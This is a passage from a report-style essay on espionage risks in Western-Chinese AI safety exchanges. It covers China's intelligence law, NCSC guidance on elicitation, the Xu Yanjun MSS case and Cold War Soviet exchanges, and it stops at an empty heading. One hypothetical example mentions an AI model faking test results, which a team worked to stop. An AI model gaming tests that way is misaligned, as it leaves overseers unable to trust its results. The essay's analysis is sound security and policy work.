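# Counterintelligence risks in AI safety exchanges between Western and Chinese scientists

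## What scientist exchanges with China involve and what they could reveal

Western and Chinese scientists meet to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing accidents or helping people who mean harm. They hold unofficial dialogues, give lectures, visit each other's institutions, attend the same conferences and write papers together. Their governments have begun to talk as well. In September 2026 the United States and China proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

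Critics fear that China's intelligence services use these exchanges to learn Western AI companies' technical secrets, or how far those companies have progressed. They argue that safety research often makes AI systems more capable too, and that a Chinese scientist who hears something useful may be unable to keep it from the state. Defenders answer that the meetings deal mostly with published or non-technical material, and that companies' real secrets leak in other ways. Some add that China's researchers would work out most of those secrets anyway. In *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), RAND accepted that there is truth in this last point, but argued that a technical lead of even a few months could still be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

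### Who meets, and in what setting

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both.

The American and Chinese governments held their first Track 1 talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Some on the American side complained privately that the Chinese delegation consisted largely of diplomats and general policy officials, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Such a delegation poses little espionage risk, because a diplomat who does not know how engineers train a model can neither reveal the method nor ask a sharp question about it. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts in the new round of talks. That would probably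 make the talks more useful, but it would also increase the espionage risk by bringing together people with technical knowledge and people who know what to ask them.

While the officials were in Geneva, American and Chinese experts met in Thailand for an unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue. Participants cannot commit their governments to anything, but DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes those in this series as influential people with close government ties, so they may still talk to officials afterwards. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, has a long-running dialogue of the same type with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes it as based on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and as a way for the two sides to explore new issues before their governments have settled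 on a position. Some of the output is public, including essays by members of both delegations on whether the two countries could work together against AI misuse by non-state groups.

Scientists from the two sides also work together less formally, through ordinary academic research. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although Americans still write a large majority of their safety papers without a foreign co-author. Companies also connect researchers in the two countries. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design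 that greatly advanced the training of AI systems worldwide. The laboratory's founding head later started a leading Chinese AI company.

Each type of exchange exposes different information. A dialogue lasts a few days and follows an agenda, though participants also talk informally over meals and drinks. A joint paper takes months, and co-authors may see drafts, code and failed experiments that are never published. A visitor to a laboratory sees who works there and what they are working on.

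### What a collector could want

Collection is the gathering of information by or for an intelligence service, whether or not the source knows about it. A collector might want secrets about AI capabilities, insight into research progress, knowledge of people, or access to systems. For example, a workshop in Singapore on keeping AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) under human control could include both an engineer from an American company and someone who will report to Beijing.

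A capability secret is unpublished technical knowledge that would help a rival build a stronger system. An engineer could reveal one while explaining how her team stopped a model from faking test results. In answering a follow-up question, she might describe an unpublished filter that the team runs over its training data. The filter also makes the model a better programmer. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, call the spread of such know-how "proliferation". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's training and makes the model both safer and more useful.

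Progress insight is knowledge of how far a company has got, what it is trying and what has worked, but not of the method itself. At the coffee break the engineer remarks that her company's monitoring works well until an agent has been running for about four days. She has not explained how the agents work, but her listener now knows that the company has agents that run for more than four days and that it has trouble monitoring them. Guest and Williams discuss a closely related risk, which they call "unintended capabilities disclosure". They mainly mean revealing a country's level of offensive or dual-use AI against its government's wishes, though they note that companies may have the same worry about their staff. They think this is most likely to happen when a participant discloses something on purpose, believing that openness builds trust, or cannot discuss a topic, such as where companies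 are investing their research effort, without revealing some of this information.

Progress insight can help a rival laboratory even when it doesn't reveal a method, because research is largely a search and a hint shortens it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laboratory has ten candidate methods for keeping agents on task for a week, that exactly one works, and that each takes a month to test. Testing them in random order would take five and a half months on average. If a remark over coffee narrows the field to two, the average falls to a month and a half. The laboratory saves four months on average, even though nobody has told it how the method works. Without the remark, it might also have given up after the sixth failure, since nobody there could be sure that any of the ten would work. This sort of insight is worth most between the American company's internal success and the public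 release, because once the company sells an agent that runs for a week, everyone knows that it can be done.

Exchanges can also reveal personal details about the scientists. At dinner, a different guest, who works on training at the same company, complains that he missed a promotion and says he would like to live nearer to his parents in Shanghai. None of this is secret, but an intelligence officer could use it to start a file on someone who might later be open to recruitment.

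Exchanges can give outsiders access to computer systems without any conversation. The organisers might set up a shared server for a joint experiment and leave the guests' accounts open after the workshop, or a participant might open an infected conference programme on a company laptop. Bucknall and colleagues list a related risk of cooperation, that a partner could put a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in software the two sides develop together.

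A careful agenda protects against some of this. Both RAND and Guest and Williams recommend non-technical subjects such as risk management and lessons from regulation, and an engineer who talks only about those is less likely to describe her data filter. But an agenda doesn't stop spies from targeting the guest with the grievance or the laptop. Guest and Williams leave such espionage against participants outside their analysis and invite others to study it, so their list of lower-risk topics is a guide to what people can safely discuss and does not address whether attending is safe.

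Influence, unlike intelligence gathering, is the effort to shape another country's opinions or policy, as when a delegate presses for a joint statement against American controls on chip exports. It can succeed without the other country losing any information. But the same contact can serve both purposes. The Communist Party's "united front" bodies exist to win over people outside the Party, including Chinese communities overseas, and the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* notes that this work necessarily gives officials chances to pick up intelligence. The two risks still need different responses, because staff can guard a secret by keeping quiet but usually have to counter a bad argument by rebutting it.

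### Why a source need not be a spy

A Chinese scientist who comes to a workshop in good faith and cares about safety can still become an intelligence source by answering questions about the trip after returning home.

China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect on 28 June 2017, makes helping the intelligence services a written legal duty. Article 7 provides that organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", as translated in Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help, and Article 16 lets their officers question individuals and examine their files, without limiting this to Chinese citizens. Tanner found no passage that explicitly allows anyone to refuse, and no definition of "intelligence" that would limit the requests. Under Article 28 of the National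 People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), a person who obstructs intelligence work risks up to fifteen days' detention or criminal prosecution, but the law does not specify whether merely failing to help counts as obstruction. The law does have safeguards on paper, since Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and Article 27 lets people report officers who exceed their powers.

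Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national centre on China, argues that the country's intelligence law confirmed an existing practice and made little practical difference to Chinese citizens. Critics sometimes treat the law as the source of the problem, but people find it hard to refuse requests because of where power lies in China, with or without a statute. Carlsson adds that the state can put pressure on people abroad through family or property in China, whatever passport they hold. Repealing Article 7 would therefore not free a scientist to say no, and its words "according to law" offer little protection. But the power to ask doesn't show how often officers actually ask AI scientists for anything, and there is little public evidence on that.

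There is some evidence about debriefing, the questioning of travellers when they return. Taipei Times (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese authorities have told AI executives who go abroad to report their plans beforehand and to brief officials afterwards on what they did and whom they met. Rules from 2020 require Chinese scholars to get their institution's permission for any international event, even an online one. The China Project's *Chinese government pressures scholars to withdraw from online panels at international conference* describes how police questioned a scholar at home for hours over a paper for an Asian studies meeting. The police seem to have cared about political control and not about technology, but the case shows that officers do follow up on academic conferences.

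A smaller group may receive instructions before they leave. According to OODA Loop, a security news service, the US State Department has said that Chinese intelligence agencies told visiting scholars to gather sensitive data on American citizens, and the FBI barred 30 Chinese scholars from the country. Plenty of knowledge also reaches China without intelligence officers being involved, and much of this transfer is legal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2020), which advises Congress, described state programmes that sponsor Chinese students abroad, reward them for returning and use overseas associations to send know-how back from those who stay.

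American agencies question travellers as well. During the Cold War a CIA office interviewed citizens who might have learned something useful overseas. Staff of the Assassination Records Review Board, who reviewed the office's files, found that in the 1950s it would talk to ordinary tourists back from the Soviet Union, but that by 1962 it wanted only travellers with "special access, knowledge, or skills", a description that would fit most people at an AI workshop. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, reported in *American academic community and CIA* (1976) that the agency was also using several hundred American academics, chiefly for leads and introductions, and that several academics abroad served its operations, mostly by collecting intelligence. More recently, according to NPR's *American Graduates Of China's Yenching Academy Are Being Questioned By The FBI*, FBI agents questioned American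 graduates of the academy, a programme in Beijing that China's education ministry partly funds. The difference is that an American who declines is not breaching any general duty to help the CIA.

Chinese officials also fear that their AI experts could divulge the country's progress while abroad, GZERO Media (2025) reported, and travel restrictions have since tightened. On 15 September 2026 China introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Leading AI experts, their spouses and their children now need permission from the central authorities even for a short private trip, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) in the Slovenian magazine Monitor. The best-informed Chinese scientists are therefore hard to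 meet outside China, and anyone who does arrive from a leading Chinese company has very probably cleared the trip with officials. Former US officials gave Beijing's concern some support when they told Chow, for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

### What a disclosure is worth

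Asking whether China could learn something from an exchange settles very little, because the answer is nearly always yes. A more useful quantity is the marginal intelligence value, meaning what a rival gains from the exchange beyond what it would have learned anyway. A rough way to estimate it is:

marginal intelligence value = time saved for the rival × chance of disclosure × chance the rival would not have learned it otherwise

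The time saved is how much sooner the rival reaches some result with the information. The chance of disclosure is the chance that the information comes out at this exchange. The last factor accounts for every other way the rival could get the information, including published papers, released products, hired engineers and hacking.

Two examples with invented numbers show how much the expected time saved by a rival can vary between exchanges. In a workshop on risk management, the participants know of a method that would save a rival three months. There is a 5% chance that someone discloses it and a 20% chance that the rival would not have learned it elsewhere. The expected saving is three months × 5% × 20%, which is 0.03 months, or about one day. In a technical collaboration, engineers discuss unpublished training work, and the method would again save three months. But the chance of disclosure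 is 20%, and the chance that the rival would not have learned it elsewhere is 90%, so the expected saving is 0.54 months, or about 16 days.

The secret is equally valuable in both cases, so the whole gap comes from the chance of disclosure and the chance that the rival would not have learned the secret otherwise. Critics and defenders tend to disagree about these two factors. Defenders who say that the talks are non-technical are arguing that disclosure is unlikely. Those who say that secrets leave by other routes are arguing that the rival would probably have learned the secret anyway. This second argument gets weaker as companies improve their security, because a rival is less likely to get a well-guarded secret by another route.

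Both results are averages. "About one day" means a 1% chance of handing over three months and otherwise nothing. The 16 days in the second case reflect an 18% chance of the same loss. A company that could not withstand losing three months might reasonably refuse that risk, even if an average of 16 days sounded tolerable.

The formula counts only time, so it also leaves out the harm that Guest and Williams describe, when a rival learns that an AI system in critical infrastructure is fragile and decides to attack it. It omits what the Western side learns and any accident that a shared safety method prevents. It gives no value to the dinner with the disgruntled guest, who may be of no use for six years and then take charge of a training team. Scoring small disclosures separately causes another problem. One remark might reveal that agents run for more than four days, another that the company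 has bought a certain type of memory chip, and a third that the team on one project has doubled. Each might score close to zero, but an analyst with all three could work out what the company is building.

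## US agency warnings and the Xu Yanjun case

American officials warn that Chinese intelligence officers use ordinary academic contact to collect technical information. Most of their public warnings are general, but court records describe one operation in more detail. An officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, brought Western aviation engineers to China to give lectures and then tried to get their employers' files.

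### The 2025 bulletin for universities

On 25 August 2025 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), published a bulletin for American universities. The FBI, the National Science Foundation and several military counterintelligence services also worked on it, according to ODNI's *NCSC and Partners Issue New Guidance to Help U.S. Colleges and Universities* (2025).

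NCSC's *Safeguarding Academia* says that "no nation has targeted Western research, science, and technology as aggressively as China." NCSC believes China tries to recruit American experts in fields including AI, quantum technology, semiconductors, optics, hypersonics and energy. But it also calls international collaboration "a cornerstone of academic excellence" and says its concern is with China's government and intelligence services, not with Chinese people or Chinese Americans.

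NCSC gives no estimate of how much China learns through academic contact rather than through hacking or hiring. It lists what it thinks foreign services want, including unpublished results, laboratory procedures, practical know-how and budget estimates. Unpublished know-how can be a capability secret, while a budget estimate is closer to progress insight.

Much of the bulletin's advice concerns elicitation, which means drawing information from someone through conversation that seems ordinary. NCSC describes three forms.

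An intelligence officer who makes personal contact may use small talk to confirm something he partly knows, to find out what a person has access to, or to judge whether that person might agree to spy. Warning signs include a professional contact who asks for more than the work requires, a suggestion to move the conversation off official channels, and a casual acquaintance who knows a surprising amount about one's research.

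Academic solicitation works through students, professors and researchers. It can be an unsolicited request to see a paper, to review one, or to speak at an international conference. Most such requests are innocent, so a request alone is weak evidence of an intelligence approach.

In academic consultation, a real or fictitious company hires a scientist for short-term advice. NCSC reports that a South Korean consulting firm advertised for American semiconductor experts to advise unnamed clients at upwards of $300 an hour, and turned out to be a front for China's military. NCSC also warns about expert networks, which are companies that sell clients time with a specialist. In the 2023 fiscal year, such companies offered paid consultations to employees of American defence contractors, sometimes with a list of questions that the employees could not have answered without revealing export-controlled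 or sensitive information. The specialist usually cannot find out who the final client is.

The bulletin's main example of elicitation involves an aerospace engineering professor in Michigan who accepted a Chinese student. She said she came from a civilian institution, but she belonged to a college for military officers. The professor said she pressed him for sensitive information about his work and seemed to want it for military satellites.

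Several of the other examples are less relevant to scientific meetings. James Lewis, a physicist at West Virginia University, pleaded guilty to fraud after he spent parental leave working in China. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his Chinese ties. Neither conviction was for handing over secrets. NCSC also attributes a Chinese advance in refuelling nuclear reactors largely to American research that was already public, and cites a Daily Mail article for the advance. If NCSC is right, China gained something valuable without needing an exchange.

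NCSC tells researchers attending conferences abroad to decide beforehand which areas of their work they will not discuss, and to notice who wants to stay in touch afterwards. It advises them to clear sensitive data off laptops and phones before they leave, to use a separate phone and email account if they can, and never to leave a device unattended. ODNI condenses some of this advice to "avoid oversharing at conferences" in a short guide for researchers.

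The NCSC bulletin does not mention AI safety exchanges, so its general advice on conferences covers AI safety workshops as it does meetings in every other field. The omission is only weak evidence that such workshops are harmless, because NCSC was writing for universities and many of the people with the most valuable AI secrets work for companies.

### Warnings and objections in 2026

On 25 June 2026 the House of Representatives' select committee on China held a hearing on economic espionage and Chinese influence in American states and cities. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, warned that partnerships which appear to benefit both sides, such as student exchanges, can be used to gather strategic information or find people to co-opt. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, listed academic collaboration as one of four parts of China's campaign, alongside hacking,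 human spies and commercial investment. He said professors and academic researchers "are all fair targets for the MSS" (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States*, hearing transcript, 2026).

Shedd put the total transfer of wealth and knowledge at about $600 billion a year but did not break down how much each route contributes. Another member of the committee, citing the FBI, gave a range of $225 billion to $600 billion that also covers counterfeit goods and pirated software. Shedd's total may include these too, so it does not show how much China gains from scientists' meetings.

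Nobody at the hearing mentioned AI safety exchanges either. Moolenaar asked about AI only in connection with distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A company can do this without meeting any of the rival's staff. Moolenaar was referring to news that the Chinese company Alibaba had done it to the American company Anthropic.

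The testimony closest to the subject of joint research came from Michael Lucci, who runs State Armor, a group that advises state governments on security. He called Chinese penetration of American universities a national-security crisis and cited the committee's reports of thousands of military-focused federal grants to universities that also worked with partners tied to China's defence industry. Those partnerships differ from a workshop on AI accidents because they concerned military technology from the start.

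*US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses and members objected to broad measures. John Yang of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights group, accepted that China's government poses a real security challenge but asked the committee to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". He wanted policies based on evidence of what a person had done, not on ancestry, and said the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began in 2018, had mostly produced cases without espionage charges. Yang also asked Congress to combine enforcement with more exchange between the two countries. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out what the United States could lose by driving people away, saying that 38% of the top AI researchers in the country are of Chinese origin.

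Jill Tokuda, another Democrat, argued that suspicion based on ethnicity is also poor counterintelligence. She said that Chinese services choose people for their access and expertise, and that many of their recruits are not of Chinese descent. Shedd partly agreed. He thought China uses whatever approach gets it what it needs, but has more ways to pressure people with Chinese family ties.

The two sides were closer on remedies than the tone of the hearing suggested. Shedd wanted companies to guard their most valuable secrets in "a small yard with high fences" and to learn more from the government about Chinese methods. He did not ask for sweeping new regulation of them. Yang also supported education, along with NSPM-33, a presidential directive that standardised what researchers must disclose when they apply for federal grants. Neither approach would require ending scientific exchanges. However,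 an engineer at a private AI company who accepts an invitation to China isn't applying for a federal grant, so the directive would do little in his case and his employer would need its own rule.

Britain's domestic security service, MI5, warned on 30 September 2026 that more than 100 UK-linked academics had worked on projects, some in AI, that Chinese intelligence secretly funded through a research institute (ABC News, *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute*, 2026). China rejected the alert (Stan, *'Imaginary and purely fabricated'*, 2026).

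### Xu Yanjun's lecture invitations

Xu Yanjun joined the MSS in 2003 and became a deputy division director in the Jiangsu provincial bureau that handles science and technology intelligence. His job was to obtain foreign military and commercial aviation technology. He usually introduced himself to foreigners as Qu Hui, a director of the Jiangsu Provincial Association for Science and Technology. The fullest public account of what he did is *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction.

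Between 2013 and 2018, Xu and his colleagues invited numerous aviation experts to China to give presentations, and paid them a fee and their travel costs. He worked with Chinese specialists from state-owned aviation companies and the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The specialists met Xu before a visit to learn which technology he wanted, talked with the guest during the visit, and afterwards judged how useful the information was and what to ask for next. Intelligence officers at scientific meetings seldom know enough to ask good technical questions, and this arrangement solved that problem.

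Xu's targets included employees of Honeywell and Boeing in the United States, Safran in France, and Fokker. The court found that he generally chose people with connections to China. This supports Shedd's position in his exchange with Tokuda, although one target, Frederic Hascoet, was a French project manager.

Xu's MSS colleagues hacked or copied the computers in visiting lecturers' hotel rooms while the lecturers were out at dinner, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. In a separate operation against a French engine maker, Xu recruited insiders at the company's factory in China and had one of them plant malware on a visiting French employee's laptop, hoping to reach the company's network in France.

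The case that led to his arrest began in March 2017 with a message on LinkedIn. David Zheng worked for GE Aviation in Cincinnati, where he specialised in engine fan blades made of composite material. Chen Feng, who said he ran the international exchange office at the Nanjing university, wrote to invite Zheng to speak there. Zheng was already planning to visit family in China and agreed to come in May. Chen offered to cover his travel costs and suggested a talk on composite materials in aircraft engines. Zheng replied that his agreement with GE did not allow him to share its proprietary information.

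So far the academic invitation and Zheng's careful answer were both ordinary. But he did not tell GE about the trip, and before leaving he downloaded five of the company's export-controlled training documents to his personal computer without permission. Nobody could lawfully take these documents abroad without a licence. According to the indictment (Department of Justice, 2018), GE had told employees not to disclose confidential information and gave them access to it only where they needed it. Those rules did not stop a specialist from copying material he could reach.

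In Nanjing, Chen introduced Zheng to Xu, who was using the name "Qu Hui". After the lecture, Chen gave Zheng $3,500 for his expenses and the talk, and Zheng understood that the money came from Xu. Xu told Zheng he was welcome to come back and give more presentations.

### From the lecture to the arrest

The FBI looked into the trip and interviewed Zheng in November 2017. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. From then on, the FBI directed Zheng's dealings with Xu. The material Xu received was bait, but his requests still show what he wanted.

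Xu's requests grew step by step. In January 2018 he asked for "system specification, design process" information. With GE's approval, Zheng emailed him a two-page company document that carried a warning about disclosing proprietary information. The warning gave Xu a chance to back out, but he continued. In February he suggested meeting in Europe during one of Zheng's business trips and asked for a copy of the file directory on Zheng's work computer. Zheng sent an edited version, The Washington Times (2018) reported. Xu then asked him to bring the computer, told him that the earlier files contained "pretty good stuff", and asked him to copy the files to a portable drive before he travelled.

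Xu also tried to keep GE from finding out. He warned Zheng not to send sensitive material from his company email account, and he proposed meeting in a coffee shop where Zheng's colleagues would not see them. On 1 April 2018 he travelled to Belgium for the meeting, posing as an employee of a technology information centre in Nanjing. Belgian police arrested him and an MSS colleague at the FBI's request. Xu was carrying $7,000 in envelopes, and police found blank memory cards, an empty hard drive, photographs of Zheng and his family, and a handwritten page of detailed questions about GE's fan blades.

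At trial, Xu claimed he had wanted only openly available information. The Sixth Circuit answered in *United States v. Xu* (2024), an earlier version of the appeal ruling, that he would then have had no need for the alias, the cover story or the precautions against Zheng's colleagues. This answer is persuasive because a person who wants a published paper can ask for it by title.

A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu on 5 November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States to stand trial, according to the Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. The judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison on 16 November 2022.

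To set the sentence, the judge had to estimate how much money Xu had intended GE to lose. The probation office started from the $107 million that GE said it cost to develop an engine, which is roughly what a thief would save. Xu's lawyers argued for zero because nobody could know what advantage GE would have lost. The judge instead used GE's profits from commercial engines and assumed that a Chinese competitor would take 1% of that business for one year. His estimate was $50,094,000, which implies annual profits of about $5 billion, and he meant it to be cautious. A company estimating its losses from a leaked AI method would have to make a similar guess.

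It is less clear what Xu got from GE than what he wanted. His convictions over the fan blades were for attempts, and by 2018 GE and the FBI knew what Zheng was sending him. The 2017 visit is more worrying because Zheng had five restricted documents on his own computer in a city where Xu's colleagues were known to copy their guests' computers. GE may well have lost those documents before the FBI was involved.

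The MSS also lost secrets in the case. Investigators took four phones from Xu and his colleague and found documents and messages about his intelligence work and his targeting of other companies, though someone remotely wiped one phone soon after the arrest. The trial then made the methods of a provincial MSS bureau public.

President Biden granted Xu clemency on 22 November 2024, Fox News reported. The reason given in the warrant, the Department of Justice's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024), was the national interest. Xu had spent a little over six and a half years in custody and had not finished his sentence. The White House later confirmed that clemency for Xu and two other Chinese nationals had secured the release of three Americans, Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage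 exchange deal*. China announced that it had received four people, whom it did not name, and described at least three of them as Chinese citizens held for "political purposes", Fortune (2024) reported.

### Ji Chaoqun's list of names

One of the other two was Ji Chaoqun, whom NCSC cites in its 2025 bulletin as an example of a student spy without mentioning that Xu was his handler. The MSS recruited Ji in China before he went to study in Chicago, and Xu formally registered him as an overseas agent in January 2014.

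Xu gave Ji the names of at least nine people in the United States whom the MSS might recruit, and Ji sent back background reports on them. Ji also had training in how to talk to FBI agents if they approached him at his university. In 2016 he joined the US Army through a programme for foreigners with skills such as fluent Chinese, hoping to gain citizenship quickly and then a top-secret clearance. According to NCSC, he planned to apply to the CIA or the FBI after that. He told an undercover FBI agent that his military identity card would get him onto any base, and offered to photograph aircraft carriers. A jury convicted him in September 2022, and a judge sentenced him to prison.

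Ji began by gathering biographical details that Xu's colleagues could use to decide whom to invite. This work involved no technical secrets. A list of participants at an AI safety workshop would supply some of the same details, since it gives names, employers and research interests. For most AI researchers, however, this information is already on LinkedIn or in their published papers, and Chen Feng reached Zheng without a conference. A workshop adds the chance to hear about someone's grievances in informal conversation, such as over dinner.

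### How an AI safety workshop compares

Some features of Xu's operation are too common in academic life to serve as warning signs of intelligence involvement. Workshops invite people to speak about their field, and hosts often pay for flights and hotels. Chinese participants may include specialists who can ask informed questions, and someone may ask them about the discussion when they get home.

The operation also differed from an ordinary workshop in other ways. Xu's colleague privately approached one engineer, Zheng, about a visit that his employer knew nothing about. An AI safety workshop normally has a published or at least shared programme, organisers from both sides, and colleagues in the room who would notice if someone began to describe an unpublished training method. Chen steered Zheng towards composite materials in engines, the technology Xu wanted, whereas a workshop on incident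 reporting or risk management can stay some distance from a company's most valuable work. The operation also led to a request for the file directory of Zheng's work computer, which would not happen at an ordinary workshop.

Because of these differences, a workshop could not easily replace Xu's whole operation, but it could replace the beginning. Xu benefited from the Nanjing lecture mainly by learning about Zheng, who had apparently come without telling his employer and had accepted cash. James Olson, a former CIA counterintelligence chief who testified at the trial, described recruitment as a step-by-step process that all intelligence services follow. He judged that the request for the laptop marked the stage at which a source begins to provide intelligence. An officer who met an AI engineer at a workshop could take the later steps by private message months afterwards, when the organisers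 were no longer involved and their agenda no longer limited the discussion.

The follow-up after a visit is therefore the best place to look for warning signs. Several of those listed by NCSC closely match Xu's messages to Zheng, including requests that go beyond normal professional contact and a preference for unofficial channels. NCSC's travel advice would have helped earlier, during the visit itself, because a clean laptop would have held no GE files for the MSS to copy during dinner.

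The comparison is less reassuring about how easily secrets can be passed on. Getting the engineering files Xu wanted required computers, memory cards and a meeting in person, but an AI engineer can give away a useful idea in a sentence or two, like the data filter in the Singapore workshop example. Xu had also planned for conversation, and the court thought that discussing his handwritten questions would have led to GE's secrets. Someone collecting AI secrets might need only that kind of conversation.

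Gathering information through conversation alone would leave little for a prosecutor to use. The evidence against Xu included an alias, cash, empty drives and messages asking for company documents. If a visitor had only asked a good question over coffee and remembered the answer, there would probably have been no case. Court records are good evidence that the MSS has used lecture invitations to seek company files, but not of how often it gathers information through conversation. A lack of prosecutions over AI safety workshops would not prove that it never does so.

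The simplest protection in Zheng's case would have been to tell GE about the invitation. The company could then have looked into his hosts, refused him permission or sent him with an empty laptop, and would have had a reason to ask him afterwards who had paid for the trip.

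## Cold War exchanges with Soviet scientists

American officials had a similar worry about Soviet scientists around 1980. Several thousand Soviet citizens a year were entering the United States on exchanges. Some came under agreements between the two governments or their academies of science, and others were graduate students and young lecturers visiting American universities. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation paid for a panel to study whether technology was leaking through such contacts. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired it. The panel's conclusions, published in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), still influence American policy on open research.

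### The alarm over Soviet visitors

The suspicion had some basis. Deutch, Killian and colleagues reported in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (1982) that Soviet bloc intelligence services screened most of the students and scholars their countries nominated for exchanges. Only a small percentage of Soviet exchange visitors had a known intelligence affiliation, but intelligence tasks were significantly more common among the scientists. Soviet travellers also had to report on their trips, and the National Academies saw evidence that a good report might help someone get permission to travel again.

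Since the mid-1950s, a US government interagency committee called COMEX had screened study programmes of visitors from communist countries. By 1982 it was formally reviewing about 7% of the programmes it screened, and it judged that about a third of those, or roughly 2.3% of all programmes screened, posed significant problems. In those cases, the government usually asked the host to change the programme or itinerary, and the visit then went ahead.

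AIP's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* dates Washington's debate over restraints on scientific communication from a 1976 Defense Science Board report. Beyond screening, the Reagan administration proposed tighter export controls, more work against industrial espionage, and an effort to persuade academics to reduce Soviet access to American research (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued that the existing exchanges endangered national security and called for exhaustive risk assessments before any new ones in science and technology. But it accepted that American specialists on the Soviet Union learned something useful by going there.

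### What the Corson panel found

The whole panel heard secret-level briefings from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and an interagency committee on technology transfer. Six members with the highest clearances, including John Deutch, who later ran the CIA, met twice more with intelligence officials.

The panel took its estimate of the losses from Admiral Bobby Inman, a senior intelligence official who had testified to the Senate in May 1982. Inman said that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70% of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union had acquired. Most of the rest came from legal purchases, publications and the work of other Soviet organisations. Deutch and colleagues agreed with him that only "a small percentage" came from contacts involving scientists and students.

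These figures are rough. The 70% covers open as well as secret methods, so it does not measure espionage alone. The figures also use different categories, since the 70% is based on who did the collecting and the small percentage on the route. It is therefore unclear where Inman would have counted a visiting physicist with an assignment from the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service.

The Soviet bloc obtained a great deal of technology through the other routes. In microelectronics, it acquired hundreds of machines for preparing silicon wafers and many hundreds more for making chips from them. American intelligence found that Soviet intelligence had acquired more than 30,000 samples of Western equipment, weapons and components and over 400,000 technical documents, according to *Moscow's Technology Parasites* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

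By comparison, the known abuses by visiting scientists were minor. Some visitors studied subjects outside their agreed field or tried to evade travel limits. In one or two incidents, a visitor did plainly illegal intelligence work. The panel asked all the American intelligence agencies and heard of no specific case in which information from an academic source had damaged national security. Deutch and colleagues also thought some officials were too quick to suspect spying. Officials had treated heavy use of the library as suspicious, although most American researchers use their own campus libraries just as heavily.

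The panel admitted that its evidence was incomplete. To prove a loss, an analyst had to show that the Soviet Union had sought some information, obtained it, absorbed it into its own technology and built a better weapon as a result. The agencies knew a lot about the first step and little about the last two. The interagency committee had been studying the problem only since late 1981, and intelligence work had concentrated on the larger routes. The agencies may therefore have found so little in universities partly because they had not looked very hard.

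Better evidence on the overall Soviet effort came later from internal Soviet documents called the Farewell papers. In a later study, the National Academies described them as a remarkable record of the effort's scope and success, but warned that Soviet officials might have exaggerated their achievements to please their superiors.

The United States also gained significant intelligence on Soviet military technology from American participants in the exchanges, according to Deutch and colleagues. More scientific information went to the Soviet Union than came back, which they attributed to American science being stronger in most fields. Among senior scientists, the flow was much closer to even.

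### How far the finding applies to AI

The panel worried more about long visits than about lectures. It distinguished scientific theory, knowledge of who was making progress in a field, equipment, and practical know-how. Researchers routinely share theory and news of progress in papers and conversation. Know-how, which especially concerned American intelligence agencies, usually passes to someone who works alongside researchers for months. On this reasoning, a joint AI project is riskier than a two-day dialogue. The panel did not treat news of progress as a serious loss, but news of an AI company's progress might save a rival months of work.

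The comparison also calls for care because much of what the Soviet Union wanted in the 1970s was machinery, which a visitor could not memorize and take home as he could an AI method. The panel saw that its finding might not last, and warned that if university research moved closer to military technology, a campus might come to look like a much better place to acquire technology illegally.

Intelligence officials also predicted that collectors would turn to universities as the government closed other routes. The panel thought it was too early to tell, because the other routes were so varied and Western controls on them still needed much more work. Collectors might similarly turn to AI exchanges as companies improve their security.

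### Four criteria for restricting research

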